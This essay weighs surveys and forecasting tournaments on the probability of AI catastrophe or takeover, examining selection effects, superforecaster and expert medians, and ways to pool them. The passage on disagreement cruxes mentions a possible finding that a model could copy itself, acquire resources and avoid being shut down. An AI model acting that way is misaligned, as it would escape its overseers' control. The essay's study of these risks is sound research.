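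Computer scientists can still spot elementary technical mistakes that outsiders can't. If the case for danger depended on something any competent programmer could see was impossible, most of them would presumably put the risk near zero. Instead, more than half of the AI researchers put it at 5% or higher. This is moderate evidence that the argument contains no such mistake. It is much weaker evidence that the true probability is near 5% rather than 1% or 20%, because a busy reader could give any of these numbers after reading an argument that looks sound on an unfamiliar subject.

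In the AI Impacts survey, 55% of these researchers also said that concerns about future risks from AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. Evidently, a fair number of them consider the public confused about AI but still give catastrophe a higher probability than they would accept for a plane crash.

### People who work at the AI companies

Employees of the leading AI companies see new models first, and their income depends on building more. In July 2026, 1,171 of these employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning of "a real risk" that AI capabilities will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow AI progress.

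The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, so people outside safety teams share this concern. But the statement contains no probability, and people could sign it for different reasons. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement helped make the possible need for coordination common knowledge. Laura Weidinger began her comment with "If it's true that AI will be as transformational as electricity". Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 1% could reasonably sign, since the signatories request only the ability to slow down if that becomes necessary.

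Signing is also a smaller sacrifice for an employee than it may seem. The signatories are asking for measures that would apply to every company, so they aren't asking their employers to fall behind rivals. Signing is therefore weaker evidence of strong belief than resigning would be. As with the researchers who spoke out in September, we can't tell from a count of signatures how many colleagues read the statement and chose not to sign.

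For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Seven interviewees worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

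That is a high proportion, but the way participants were recruited explains some of it. Field and colleagues found seven of them by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion" (the idea that AI which improves AI could set off a runaway process), and eight through workshops on topics such as self-improving models. The other ten came from recommendations and from contacts made through an alignment training programme. Nearly everyone approached was therefore already interested in the subject, and 86% of those approached didn't take part.

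Researchers at large don't dismiss the idea either. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median respondent gave about an even chance that the argument for such a feedback loop was broadly correct. But the median estimate was only 10% for the chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at every profession within two years of matching them.

The academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than the company researchers, although both groups had passed similar filters. The company researchers may know more, since they work with unreleased models and see how much those models speed up their own work. They may also have absorbed their employers' outlook, or have joined because they already expected rapid progress. Too few people were interviewed in each group to distinguish between these explanations.

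Financial incentives could distort company researchers' estimates in either direction. An engineer whose shares are worth millions has a reason to believe the product is safe. But the belief that the product could transform the world, for good or ill, makes the work feel important and appeals to investors. One start-up founder told Field and colleagues that the AI companies need to raise another $20 billion every year, and that this depends on managing investors' expectations. Speaking about danger could also once harm a researcher's reputation, although a statement with more than a thousand signatures suggests that this risk has mostly gone.

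The surveys show little overall effect. In the AI Impacts data, researchers in industry and in universities both had a median of 5% on the extinction questions. Karanam reports that the same share of each group named existential risk as their greatest worry. However, O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in companies were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI. The opposite incentives may roughly cancel out, or they may both be weak. But "industry" in these surveys ranges from banks to small start-ups, and people in industry made up a much smaller share of AI Impacts' respondents than of those who didn't reply. A survey limited to the few companies that build the most advanced models might give different results.

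Such a survey would become more valuable if those companies stopped releasing their best systems, because academics and other outsiders would then be judging the risk from older systems and relying more on what employees chose to tell them. Of the 20 participants who gave Field and colleagues a clear view, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected them to release such models to the public.

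## What forecasters with track records estimate

Alignment researchers, AI researchers and company employees all chose to work on AI. Superforecasters earned their title by predicting political and economic events better than thousands of other volunteers, regardless of their views on AI. They therefore look like neutral judges between people who joined a field because they were worried about an AI catastrophe and people who may avoid the subject because it threatens their work.

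### What the record covers

The first superforecasters emerged from a four-year tournament that began in 2011 under IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. According to *Asking Better Questions* (2023), Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers recruited volunteers online, picked out the top 2% and put them in teams. These teams won easily, even against intelligence analysts. Tetlock concluded that a forecaster's mindset mattered more than expertise.

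That record covers questions that resolve within about two years. A review by Luke Muehlhauser, cited in *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, found no good data on whether people with this skill can also forecast much further ahead. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes one of the few relevant tests, in which people forecast the effects of development programmes after two to nine years. Superforecasters were better than academics at estimating the ranges the effects would fall into. This is mildly encouraging, but 2100 is much more than nine years away, and development programmes have many precedents.

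Track records are also weak evidence of who forecasts rare events well. Suppose one forecaster gives each of ten unrelated disasters a 0.38% chance, another gives each a 3% chance, and none of them happens. The likelihood ratio in favour of the first forecaster is only 1.3. It would be about 14 after 100 such questions, but no forecaster has a record of 100 resolved questions about human extinction.

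AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that extinction from AI is too unlike past events for anyone to estimate its odds from experience. If so, superforecasters have no reference class to start from, which is as much a problem for an estimate of 0.38% as for one of 25%.

### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, including 32 on AI, answered questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They worked in teams, and later the two groups exchanged arguments and revised their forecasts.

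Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that extinction meant a population below 5,000. A catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humanity died within five years. The medians for AI come from Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*, and the other medians come from Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

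| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts on the subject | Ratio of the odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% | 6 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.5 |

The superforecasters' probability of extinction by AI is 18% of their probability of AI catastrophe. For the experts, the ratio is 25%. So the two groups roughly agree about how likely an AI catastrophe would be to kill almost everyone, and disagree mainly about how likely a catastrophe is. The difficulty of reaching people in remote places, which came up as an argument against extinction, therefore can't explain much of the gap between the groups.

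The experts were also a selected group. About 42% had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, which suggests that a general sense of how fragile the world is affected their answers about AI.

Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. The institute couldn't pay anyone for being right about 2100, so it offered bonuses for persuasive explanations and for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts. Even the most active participants seldom changed their minds. Some later blamed the format. One recalled waiting more than a week for feedback on a forecast, by which time they had forgotten their reasoning. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

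*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views when the risk of being proved wrong was remote. It notes that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. The paper's explanation predicts this pattern, but someone who expects AI to become dangerous only once it far exceeds human ability would give the same answers without bias.

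The same worried participants also overestimated how worried others were. Across the tournament, those who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* counts this as a reason to trust the superforecasters over the experts, but it is a fairly weak one. Superforecasters were the largest group, so anyone who shared their outlook and assumed others did too may have scored well. And a person whose colleagues are all worried could easily misjudge how worried strangers are and still be right about AI.

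### How the forecasts have fared

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
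| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. The four results aren't independent, because they all stem from the same surprise, that language models improved very fast. Counted as a single observation, they favour the experts' view of AI by a likelihood ratio of perhaps between 2 and 4. Treating them as independent would give a ratio of about 65.

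The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on the climate questions. Hydrogen from renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. In both fields the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did. Perhaps people enter a field partly because they expect it to move quickly. The experts were closer to the truth about AI, which happened to move quickly, but further from it about climate technology.

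Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical individual failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue.

More importantly, accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk. The reason to prefer superforecasters is that people who forecast well in the short run should also forecast better in the long run. The superforecasters' figure would have gained some support if the most accurate participants had also given the lowest estimates of AI risk, but they didn't. Thirty-eight questions may be too few to detect a modest correlation, and the next batch resolves in 2030.

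The superforecasters' low estimate depended partly on expecting slow progress. In 2022 the median superforecaster gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030, while the median expert gave 9%. When the institute asked superforecasters to assume that AGI or something similarly transformative would arrive by 2070, their estimate of extinction by 2100 more than quadrupled, to about 1%. Someone who accepts their reasoning about danger but thinks they underestimated the speed of progress should use a figure nearer 1% than 0.38%.

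### Percentages and "1 in X"

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up survey, it gave people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". This time the median was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. For extinction from any cause, the median went from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

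It isn't clear that the second format measures people's beliefs more accurately. Its examples, such as the 1-in-10-million chance that a random newborn becomes US president, may have drawn answers towards numbers of that size, much as a percentage scale draws them towards whole numbers. The follow-up changed both the format and the examples. To separate their effects, one reader proposed giving some people examples of rare events as percentages and others examples of common events as odds, such as a 1-in-6 chance of rolling a five.

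If AI researchers are as suggestible as these graduates, their median of 5% may be a poor guide to what they believe, but Katja Grace of AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt this. Someone who thinks the chance is 0.0001% and wants to write a whole number would write 0% or 1%, so it's hard to see why they would write 5%. Many respondents wrote 10% or more, and it would be strange if they too had meant a minuscule chance. Researchers have also seen the effect only once, as far as she knows, and nobody has shown that the lower answers are more reliable.

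Her first two reasons are convincing. For the median to fall to one in a million, half of the AI researchers would have to believe the probability is that low, including some who wrote 5% or more. She also points out that researchers who had thought more about the subject didn't give lower answers, but this is weaker evidence, since worry may have led them to think about it.

Superforecasters use probabilities constantly and are probably less suggestible than graduates, but nobody seems to have tested them in the same way, and a small estimate has more room to shift. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low. The superforecasters'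 0.38% is best read as "well under 1%".

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

Participants in 2022 may have failed to agree because they spread their attention over dozens of questions and never really engaged with the case about AI. In April and May 2023 the institute therefore had 22 people discuss only AI for eight weeks, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

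The project recruited participants because they disagreed. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, and the other two were domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were all domain experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The two sides were therefore more extreme than superforecasters and AI experts in general. The project defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

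| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, before | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| By 2100, AI exceeds humans in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| A severe outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

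In log-odds, the gap shrank from 5.8 to 5.3, or by about 8%. Some of that change did not come from the discussions. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to focus more on the risk after the release of GPT-4. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the disagreement.

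Different expectations for the next few years don't explain much of the gap either. Participants looked for "cruxes", questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. The sceptics gave such a finding a chance of about 1%, and said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. Without such a finding, their estimate would hardly change, because they didn't expect one.

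Timing explains only part of the disagreement between the two sides, although the last row of the table seems to show that it explains most of it, and Karger put a lot of weight on that row. The severe outcomes in that question included a halving of the population and very low human well-being, as well as extinction. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3 percentage points of it would fall before 2100, which is still about 19 times their 0.12% for existential catastrophe. So the sceptics must also think either that the danger will mostly come later or that most of the bad outcomes would be much less severe than an existential catastrophe. The rest of the evidence suggests both, since they expected humans to remain in charge for four more centuries and doubted that an advanced AI would find it easy to kill everyone.

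Rosenberg and colleagues think the deeper cause was a difference in outlook. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants used what happened to large mammals when humans arrived as their starting point and were more willing to trust multi-step theoretical arguments. One of the most informative questions for each side was whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030, so people's confidence in their group was helping to keep their estimates from changing.

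A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project thought that an argument that can't persuade intelligent people with a good predictive record is very unlikely to be good enough. The commenter added that the superforecasters had little to lose by raising their estimates to 2% or 3%, while people who work on AI safety have a strong motive to believe their work matters enormously.

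The second point is fair, but the sceptics' unchanged estimates are weaker evidence against the theoretical arguments about AI than they seem. The sceptics generally found those arguments unpersuasive and said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their minds. Those demonstrations hadn't happened by 2023, so people with that policy would have stayed near 0.1% whether or not the theory was correct. If they had a 95% chance of staying there with a sound argument and a 99% chance with an unsound one, the likelihood ratio against the argument is only 1.04.

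### The expert panel of 2026

The figures from 2022 and 2023 predate most of the AI progress that readers know about. Since 2025 the institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks the same people for new forecasts every month or so. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 "carefully chosen" experts from industry, academia and policy. The organisers looked for prominent people: highly cited computer scientists, well-known economists, technical staff at the leading AI companies and influential people at policy organisations. The group consists of 119 policy experts, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry and 68 economists. The panel also has 60 superforecasters.

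Choosing panelists for their prominence partly avoids the problem of volunteers who answer because the topic alarms them. But everyone on the panel agreed to answer questions about AI for years, and some of the policy experts work for organisations that study its dangers.

The ninth round ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe under two assumptions about AI progress. As in 2022, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of people within five years. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, while in the rapid-progress scenario it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

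| AI-related catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The slow figure for 2100 is almost the same as the superforecasters' 2.1% from 2022, and the rapid figure is close to the AI experts' 12%. Much of the old disagreement could therefore have been about how fast AI would improve, although the median sceptic and the median worried person agreed in 2023 on how likely powerful AI was by 2100.

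These figures are probabilities of catastrophe, not extinction. If 18% to 25% of such catastrophes went on to kill nearly everyone, as the 2022 medians imply, the panel's estimates would correspond to an extinction risk of about 0.4% to 0.5% with slow progress and 2% with rapid progress. These extinction figures exclude permanent loss of control, which the AI Impacts and summit figures include.

Which column to use depends on how fast the reader expects AI to progress. In 2025, panellists predicted on average that only 23% of the panel would say at the end of 2030 that the rapid scenario had come closest to what happened. That figure may be too low, since both groups in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI's progress on the MATH benchmark and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

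The best comparison between superforecasters and experts on mass death is still the one from 2022, because the institute's post gives no superforecaster median for this catastrophe. The post does compare them on a smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave this 70%, experts 62% and the public 35%. Evidently superforecasters don't generally play down AI's dangers. If they are still less worried than experts, it must be because they think a harmful event is less likely to grow into a vast one.

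### Whether forecasters are selected too

Forecasters who come to believe that AI will probably kill everyone may stop entering tournaments and go to work on the problem. The estimate from those who remain would then be low partly because the convinced had left, just as alignment researchers' estimate is high partly because people worried about AI are more likely to join the field.

This must happen sometimes, but it can't explain much. Suppose that superforecasters' estimates originally had a spread of 2.4 in log-odds, the value calculated earlier for AI researchers, and that the most worried tenth left. The median of those who stayed would be the 45th percentile of the original group, so a measured median of 0.38% would imply an original median of about 0.5%. The most worried 62% would have had to leave for the median to fall from 3%, the AI experts' figure in the tournament. Superforecasters'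 estimates may be more widely spread, but even with a spread of 4, 40% would have had to leave. No one has reported departures on nearly that scale.

The way people become superforecasters is a bigger concern. Suppose a tournament asks whether each of 100 dramatic changes will happen within a year, and 10 of them do. Someone who says 10% every time will have an average squared error of 0.09, while someone who says 25% every time will have 0.11. The first person becomes a superforecaster because of their lower error, but the second would have won if 25 of the changes had happened. A tournament therefore selects people whose sense of how fast the world changes suits the years and subjects it covers. Tournaments on politics and economics in the early 2010s may have favoured people who expected little to change.

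Such people could have no opinion on AI when they become superforecasters and still tend to underestimate it. The results for the AI questions fit this explanation, since they surprised the superforecasters more than the experts. But the same caution made the superforecasters more accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. Their caution about AI is good judgement if AI resembles most technologies and a bias if it doesn't, and we can't tell which from their record.

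Temperament may also explain some of the difference between the groups' estimates, if conscientious people become superforecasters and adventurous ones become AI safety researchers. In the 2023 project, the sceptics spent more time on each question and were more likely to meet deadlines. Some early reviewers of the report guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experience. The institute would like to study the effect of temperament but hasn't measured it.

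Other forecasters with good records are much more worried. Thirteen members of Samotsvety, a group that has done very well in forecasting competitions, gave an average 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. A takeover need not kill anyone, so this number isn't directly comparable with the tournament's 0.38% for extinction or 2.1% for catastrophe. The group may also have closer ties to people who worry about AI. Still, the gap between 2.1% and 25% is 2.7 in log-odds, wider than the gap between superforecasters and AI experts in the tournament, so a reader who selects forecasters by track record still has to decide which ones to use.

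## Choosing among the groups and combining them

Most people who know a lot about AI catastrophe took it seriously before they began to study it. The opinions of AI researchers, computer scientists and forecasters are less distorted by this selection effect, but these groups know less about the question.

This trade-off can be close, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose alignment researchers' median is off by 0.8 in log-odds for ordinary reasons, such as an objection nobody has thought of, and the entry filter adds 1.5. Suppose AI researchers' ordinary error is 1.5, because they have studied the question less, and their filters add only 0.5. If these errors are unrelated, the typical total is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is √(0.8² + 1.5²), or 1.7, for alignment researchers and 1.6 for AI researchers. But if a reader knew the size of the alignment researchers'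 filter to within about 1, she could subtract it, and their total would fall to 1.3. A large distortion of known size therefore does less harm than a lack of study, and measuring the filters would help more than searching for a group that has none.

| | Alignment researchers | AI researchers | Computer scientists in general | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevant knowledge | Years spent on the arguments | How AI models work, though few have studied the risk | Software and security | Forecasting in general, with weeks or months on AI |
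| Entry filter | Probably strong, raising estimates | Weak, probably lowering them | Very weak | Weak, but tournaments may favour people who expect little change |
| Incentives | Jobs and status depend on the danger being real | Careers depend on AI being worth building | Mixed | Few, but no reward for being right about 2100 |
| Survey quality | Dozens of answers, mostly by invitation | Thousands of answers, 15% response | Attitudes, with no usable probability | 89 people, asked only about deaths |
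| Track record | Nobody has scored them as a group | Expected mathematics to progress too slowly | None on this subject | Excellent on short-range politics, poor on AI |

Without a usable probability, computer scientists in general drop out of the calculations below.

### Four ways to choose

Deferring to specialists works well with doctors and engineers, partly because we can see whether their patients recover and their bridges stand, and so learn which of them to trust. Alignment researchers' forecasts of catastrophe haven't been tested in this way. Deferring to these researchers also leaves open which of them to trust, since those at MIRI gave much higher estimates than the rest.

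Adopting the wider field's estimates isn't neutral, because it means siding with a majority against a minority. Trammell used to assume in his own research that his circle was no better informed than other people, and to act on what others believed. In *Ingroup deference* he concludes that this only hides a choice, since "others" don't have a single opinion and somebody has to decide whether to average over conference authors, everyone in computing or every adult.

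Trammell's rule is to trust a group more if its unusual belief came from research and less if its members held the belief from the start, but most readers of surveys about AI don't know which applies. A commenter objected that effective altruists had always been open by temperament to science-fiction possibilities, and that such possibilities had increasingly come true, so the temperament deserved some trust. Trammell replied that everyone else can see that record too, and that a modest person needs some reason to think she weighs it better than they do.

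Superforecasters have the best record on short-range questions, but in the 2022 tournament, accuracy was almost unrelated to views on long-term risk. Choosing them therefore means betting that a general sense of how slowly the world changes is more useful here than knowledge of AI. It also means preferring them to Samotsvety's forecasters, who gave a much higher estimate.

The remaining option is to ignore polls and judge the arguments directly. This doesn't escape selection, because the reader will mostly meet arguments from the side that worked harder to develop them, and she may stop reading when she loses patience. She is also only one person. Suppose her own judgement is typically off by 2 in log-odds, a pooled estimate is off by 1, and the errors are unrelated. The most accurate combination weights each by the inverse of its squared error, which gives her own judgement a fifth of the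 weight. If she learned the arguments from alignment researchers, her errors are related to theirs, and a fifth is too much.

### Discounting a group because of its opinion

Someone who expects a catastrophe can dismiss AI researchers for underestimating the danger, and a sceptic can dismiss alignment researchers for exaggerating it. Both are choosing experts by whether the experts agree with them. This violates a principle that Christensen calls Independence in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* (2011). Under this principle, when you assess someone's opinion of a claim to decide whether to change your own, you should leave out the reasoning that led you to your own opinion.

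His main example is two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. They have equally good records, but one gets $43 and the other $45. Neither may argue that the other must have made a mistake because her own answer is right. Each should think the two answers are about equally likely to be correct. Either could still trust her friend less for having drunk more wine, because that reason doesn't depend on what the bill comes to.

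The argument from selection passes this test because it uses facts about how people came to join a field, which would be just as relevant if AI were certain to kill everyone. The complaint that AI researchers have barely studied the question passes too. But it's easy to fail the test when estimating the size of a filter. The summit's median is 1.8 higher than AI researchers' in log-odds. A sceptic who concludes from this gap alone that the entry filter raised the summit's median by 1.8 has assumed that AI researchers are right, so correcting for the filter will always givetheir answer.

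Adam Elga (2007) defends a closely related position in *Reflection and Disagreement*. On his equal weight view, when an adviser disagrees with you, you should be as confident that you are right as you would have been if you had considered that kind of disagreement beforehand. Suppose you and an equally good judge give opposite verdicts on 20 unrelated claims, and you trust your own verdict at 70% each time. You should then be about 95% sure that you were right more often than she was. You would have convinced yourself that you are the better judge without checking any of the answers, which Elga considers absurd.

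On Elga's view, people need to revise their opinions less when they also disagree about many related questions. He imagines Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she thinks Beth is wrong about the related questions and so likely to be wrong about abortion too. She therefore doesn't count Beth as an equal, and Elga's view doesn't require her to move halfway towards Beth's opinion. Elga accepts that when a subject's questions are this closely connected, the people we count as equals tend to be those who already agree with us.

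The question of AI catastrophe is tangled up with others, including whether trained systems will have goals, how suddenly they will improve and how far to trust theoretical arguments. Alignment researchers and sceptics could therefore each follow Elga's rule perfectly and still listen mainly to their own side. The rule keeps people from having to suspend judgement on everything, but it means they take advice from people selected by an entry filter. Christensen isn't convinced that the common ground disappears so completely, since Ann still knows that Beth is intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments.

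Wide disagreement can also be evidence that one side is badly unreliable. Christensen imagines that 99% of almanacs are 98% accurate and the other 1% are almost always wrong. You know yours came from a good publisher. If a stranger's almanac contradicts yours on one true-or-false claim, your confidence in that claim should fall from 98% to about 60%. If the two disagree on 17 claims in a row, the stranger almost certainly has one of the bad almanacs, and you can go back to trusting yours. But this works only because you had separate evidence about your own almanac. If alignment researchers and superforecasters disagree on one question after another, a reader who belongs to none of the groups learns that at least one of the two is badly wrong, but not which.

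Kelly (2010) objects in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence* that splitting the difference ignores the evidence the two people were arguing about. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 20%, and one person says 20% and the other 80%. Under the equal weight view, both should move to 50%, although one of them had made no mistake. If they had instead said 70% and 90%, they would meet at 80% and count as reasonable, although both had misread the evidence. On Kelly's Total Evidence View, what it is reasonable to believe depends on both the original evidence and who believes what.

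Christensen replies that a rule for responding to disagreement isn't meant to repair every earlier mistake. The people at 70% and 90% have responded correctly to each other but are still wrong about the evidence. He also agrees with Kelly that a bystander who can assess the evidence, and then hears one person say 20% and another 80%, should end up below 50%.

Readers of surveys on AI risk are bystanders, so both philosophers would let them give the arguments some weight of their own. How much weight depends on how well readers can judge the arguments, which they can't learn from how convincing the arguments feel. The principle is also still in dispute. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) offers counterexamples to Christensen's wording and proposes a replacement that avoids them. The part that matters for choosing among groups is the ban on circular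 dismissals, which seems likely to remain in any rewording.

### Time on the subject against track record

Ben Garfinkel applied these questions to Yudkowsky in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). Yudkowsky has probably thought about AI risk for longer than anyone else, and by then he was saying that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel argued that people shouldn't defer to him more than to any other intelligent person who has spent a lot of time on the subject. He cited several of Yudkowsky's predictions that he considered dramatic and overconfident.

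| When | What Yudkowsky expected | Garfinkel's verdict in 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1999 | Transformative nanotechnology by 2010, with extinction as the default result | Wrong |
| 2001 | His own small team would build superhuman AI, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Wrong |
| 2008 | A few programmers with little computing power would create an AI that rewrites itself and takes over | Very likely wrong, since progress has taken huge amounts of computing power and data |
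| Early 2010s | About a 50% chance of doom | Far too confident, because the arguments relied on a very sudden takeoff |

Garfinkel called the examples cherry-picked and said that a fuller survey would make Yudkowsky's record look better. Yudkowsky was only about 20 when he made the first prediction. A commenter on *[Link-post] On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* asked why Garfinkel hadn't used a fair sample. This is a serious complaint, because a critic looking for four failures could find them in a good record or a poor one. If a good forecaster and a poor one each make 60 bold predictions, and the good one gets 70% right and the poor one 40%, they will have 18 and 36 failures. The examples show that Yudkowsky's record isn't perfect, but not whether it is better or worse than other people's.

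Another commenter there suggested that people in the field who disagree with Yudkowsky mostly don't bother to engage with him or the communities around him. If so, anyone who judges his standing by those communities will overestimate it.

Richard Ngo, another writer on AI risk, objected more strongly. He called Yudkowsky one of the best few thinkers on a very hard problem, and wrote that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground. Most people with cleaner records have made no big claims. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but thought that deference mainly helps us decide which ideas to take seriously. He also warned that rewarding accurate probabilities favours cautious people who repeat the average view, and that everyone ends up deferring to people who are only repeating others' views.

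Garfinkel answered that being an unusually original thinker is different from having unusually reliable probabilities, and that it matters whether the chance of everyone dying soon is 5% or 99%. This seems right. The threshold model also gives a reason to expect originality and overconfidence to go together, because the first people to accept an idea do so before there is much evidence, so they are likely to need little convincing.

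Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, gave an example of how much the probability of doom from AI can matter. Preventing an engineered pandemic from ending humanity is useful only if AI doesn't end it anyway. If the chance of doom from AI is 50%, such work loses half its value. If the chance is 99.99%, a figure Shah had heard second-hand as Yudkowsky's, the work keeps only a ten-thousandth of its value. Ngo guessed that Yudkowsky's considered estimate was nearer 95%, which would leave a twentieth.

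Ngo instead proposed correcting Yudkowsky's figures for overconfidence and then giving them a lot of weight. Suppose Yudkowsky gives his key claims a 90% probability and Ngo gives them 10%. If Ngo halves the 90% and gives it 30% of the weight, his estimate becomes 0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10%, or about 20%. Ngo thought that doubling an estimate like this would seldom change a decision about grants. Shah disagreed, because doubling the share of money or time that one outlook receives is a large change.

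Ngo (2022), in *Making decisions using multiple worldviews*, went further and proposed deferring to people's advice instead of their probabilities. A commenter on *Ingroup deference* supported this with an example in which you think a plan has a 90% chance of earning $1,000 and experts think it has a 10% chance of earning $100. If you average the chances and the payoffs separately, you get 50% of $550, or $275. Averaging your expected value of $900 and the experts' $10 gives $455. The example shows that chances and payoffs shouldn't be averaged separately, but it doesn't require giving up probabilities, since someone who thinks it equally likely that she or the experts are right also gets $455. For AI, each group's estimate of the danger should likewise be combined with its own estimate of how much anyone can do about it before averaging across groups.

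In his post, Garfinkel also considers averaging the views of intelligent people who have spent a reasonable amount of time on AI risk. He says in a footnote that this is better than following Yudkowsky but still far from ideal, since some people deserve more weight than others and selection effects may make the average too high. Garfinkel's own estimate of the risk this century was a low-to-mid single-digit percentage at the time.

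### A combination with numbers

To combine the groups, a reader has to choose a correction for each one and a weight. The pooled log-odds are then

pooled log-odds = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + w₃L₃

where each L is a group's corrected log-odds and the weights w add up to 1. The corrections in the table are assumptions.

| Group | Median | Log-odds | Correction | Corrected log-odds | Corrected median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
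| Alignment researchers | 25% | −1.10 | −1.5 | −2.60 | 6.9% |
| AI researchers | 5% | −2.94 | −0.5 | −3.44 | 3.1% |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | −5.57 | +1.5 | −4.07 | 1.7% |

The example assumes a somewhat weaker filter for alignment researchers than for philosophers of religion, where the effect was 2.0 to 2.7 on this scale. It lowers AI researchers' figure slightly to allow for response bias. It raises superforecasters' figure by 1.0 to match their own estimate for a world with AGI by 2070, and by another 0.5 because their question left out permanent disempowerment.

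With equal weights, the pooled log-odds are −3.37, which is a probability of 3.3%. The next table varies the weights across its columns and the corrections down its rows, both listed in the order alignment researchers, AI researchers, superforecasters.

| Corrections | Equal weights | 60%, 30%, 10% | 10%, 30%, 60% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.9% | 10.9% | 1.3% |
| As above (−1.5, −0.5, +1.5) | 3.3% | 4.7% | 2.3% |
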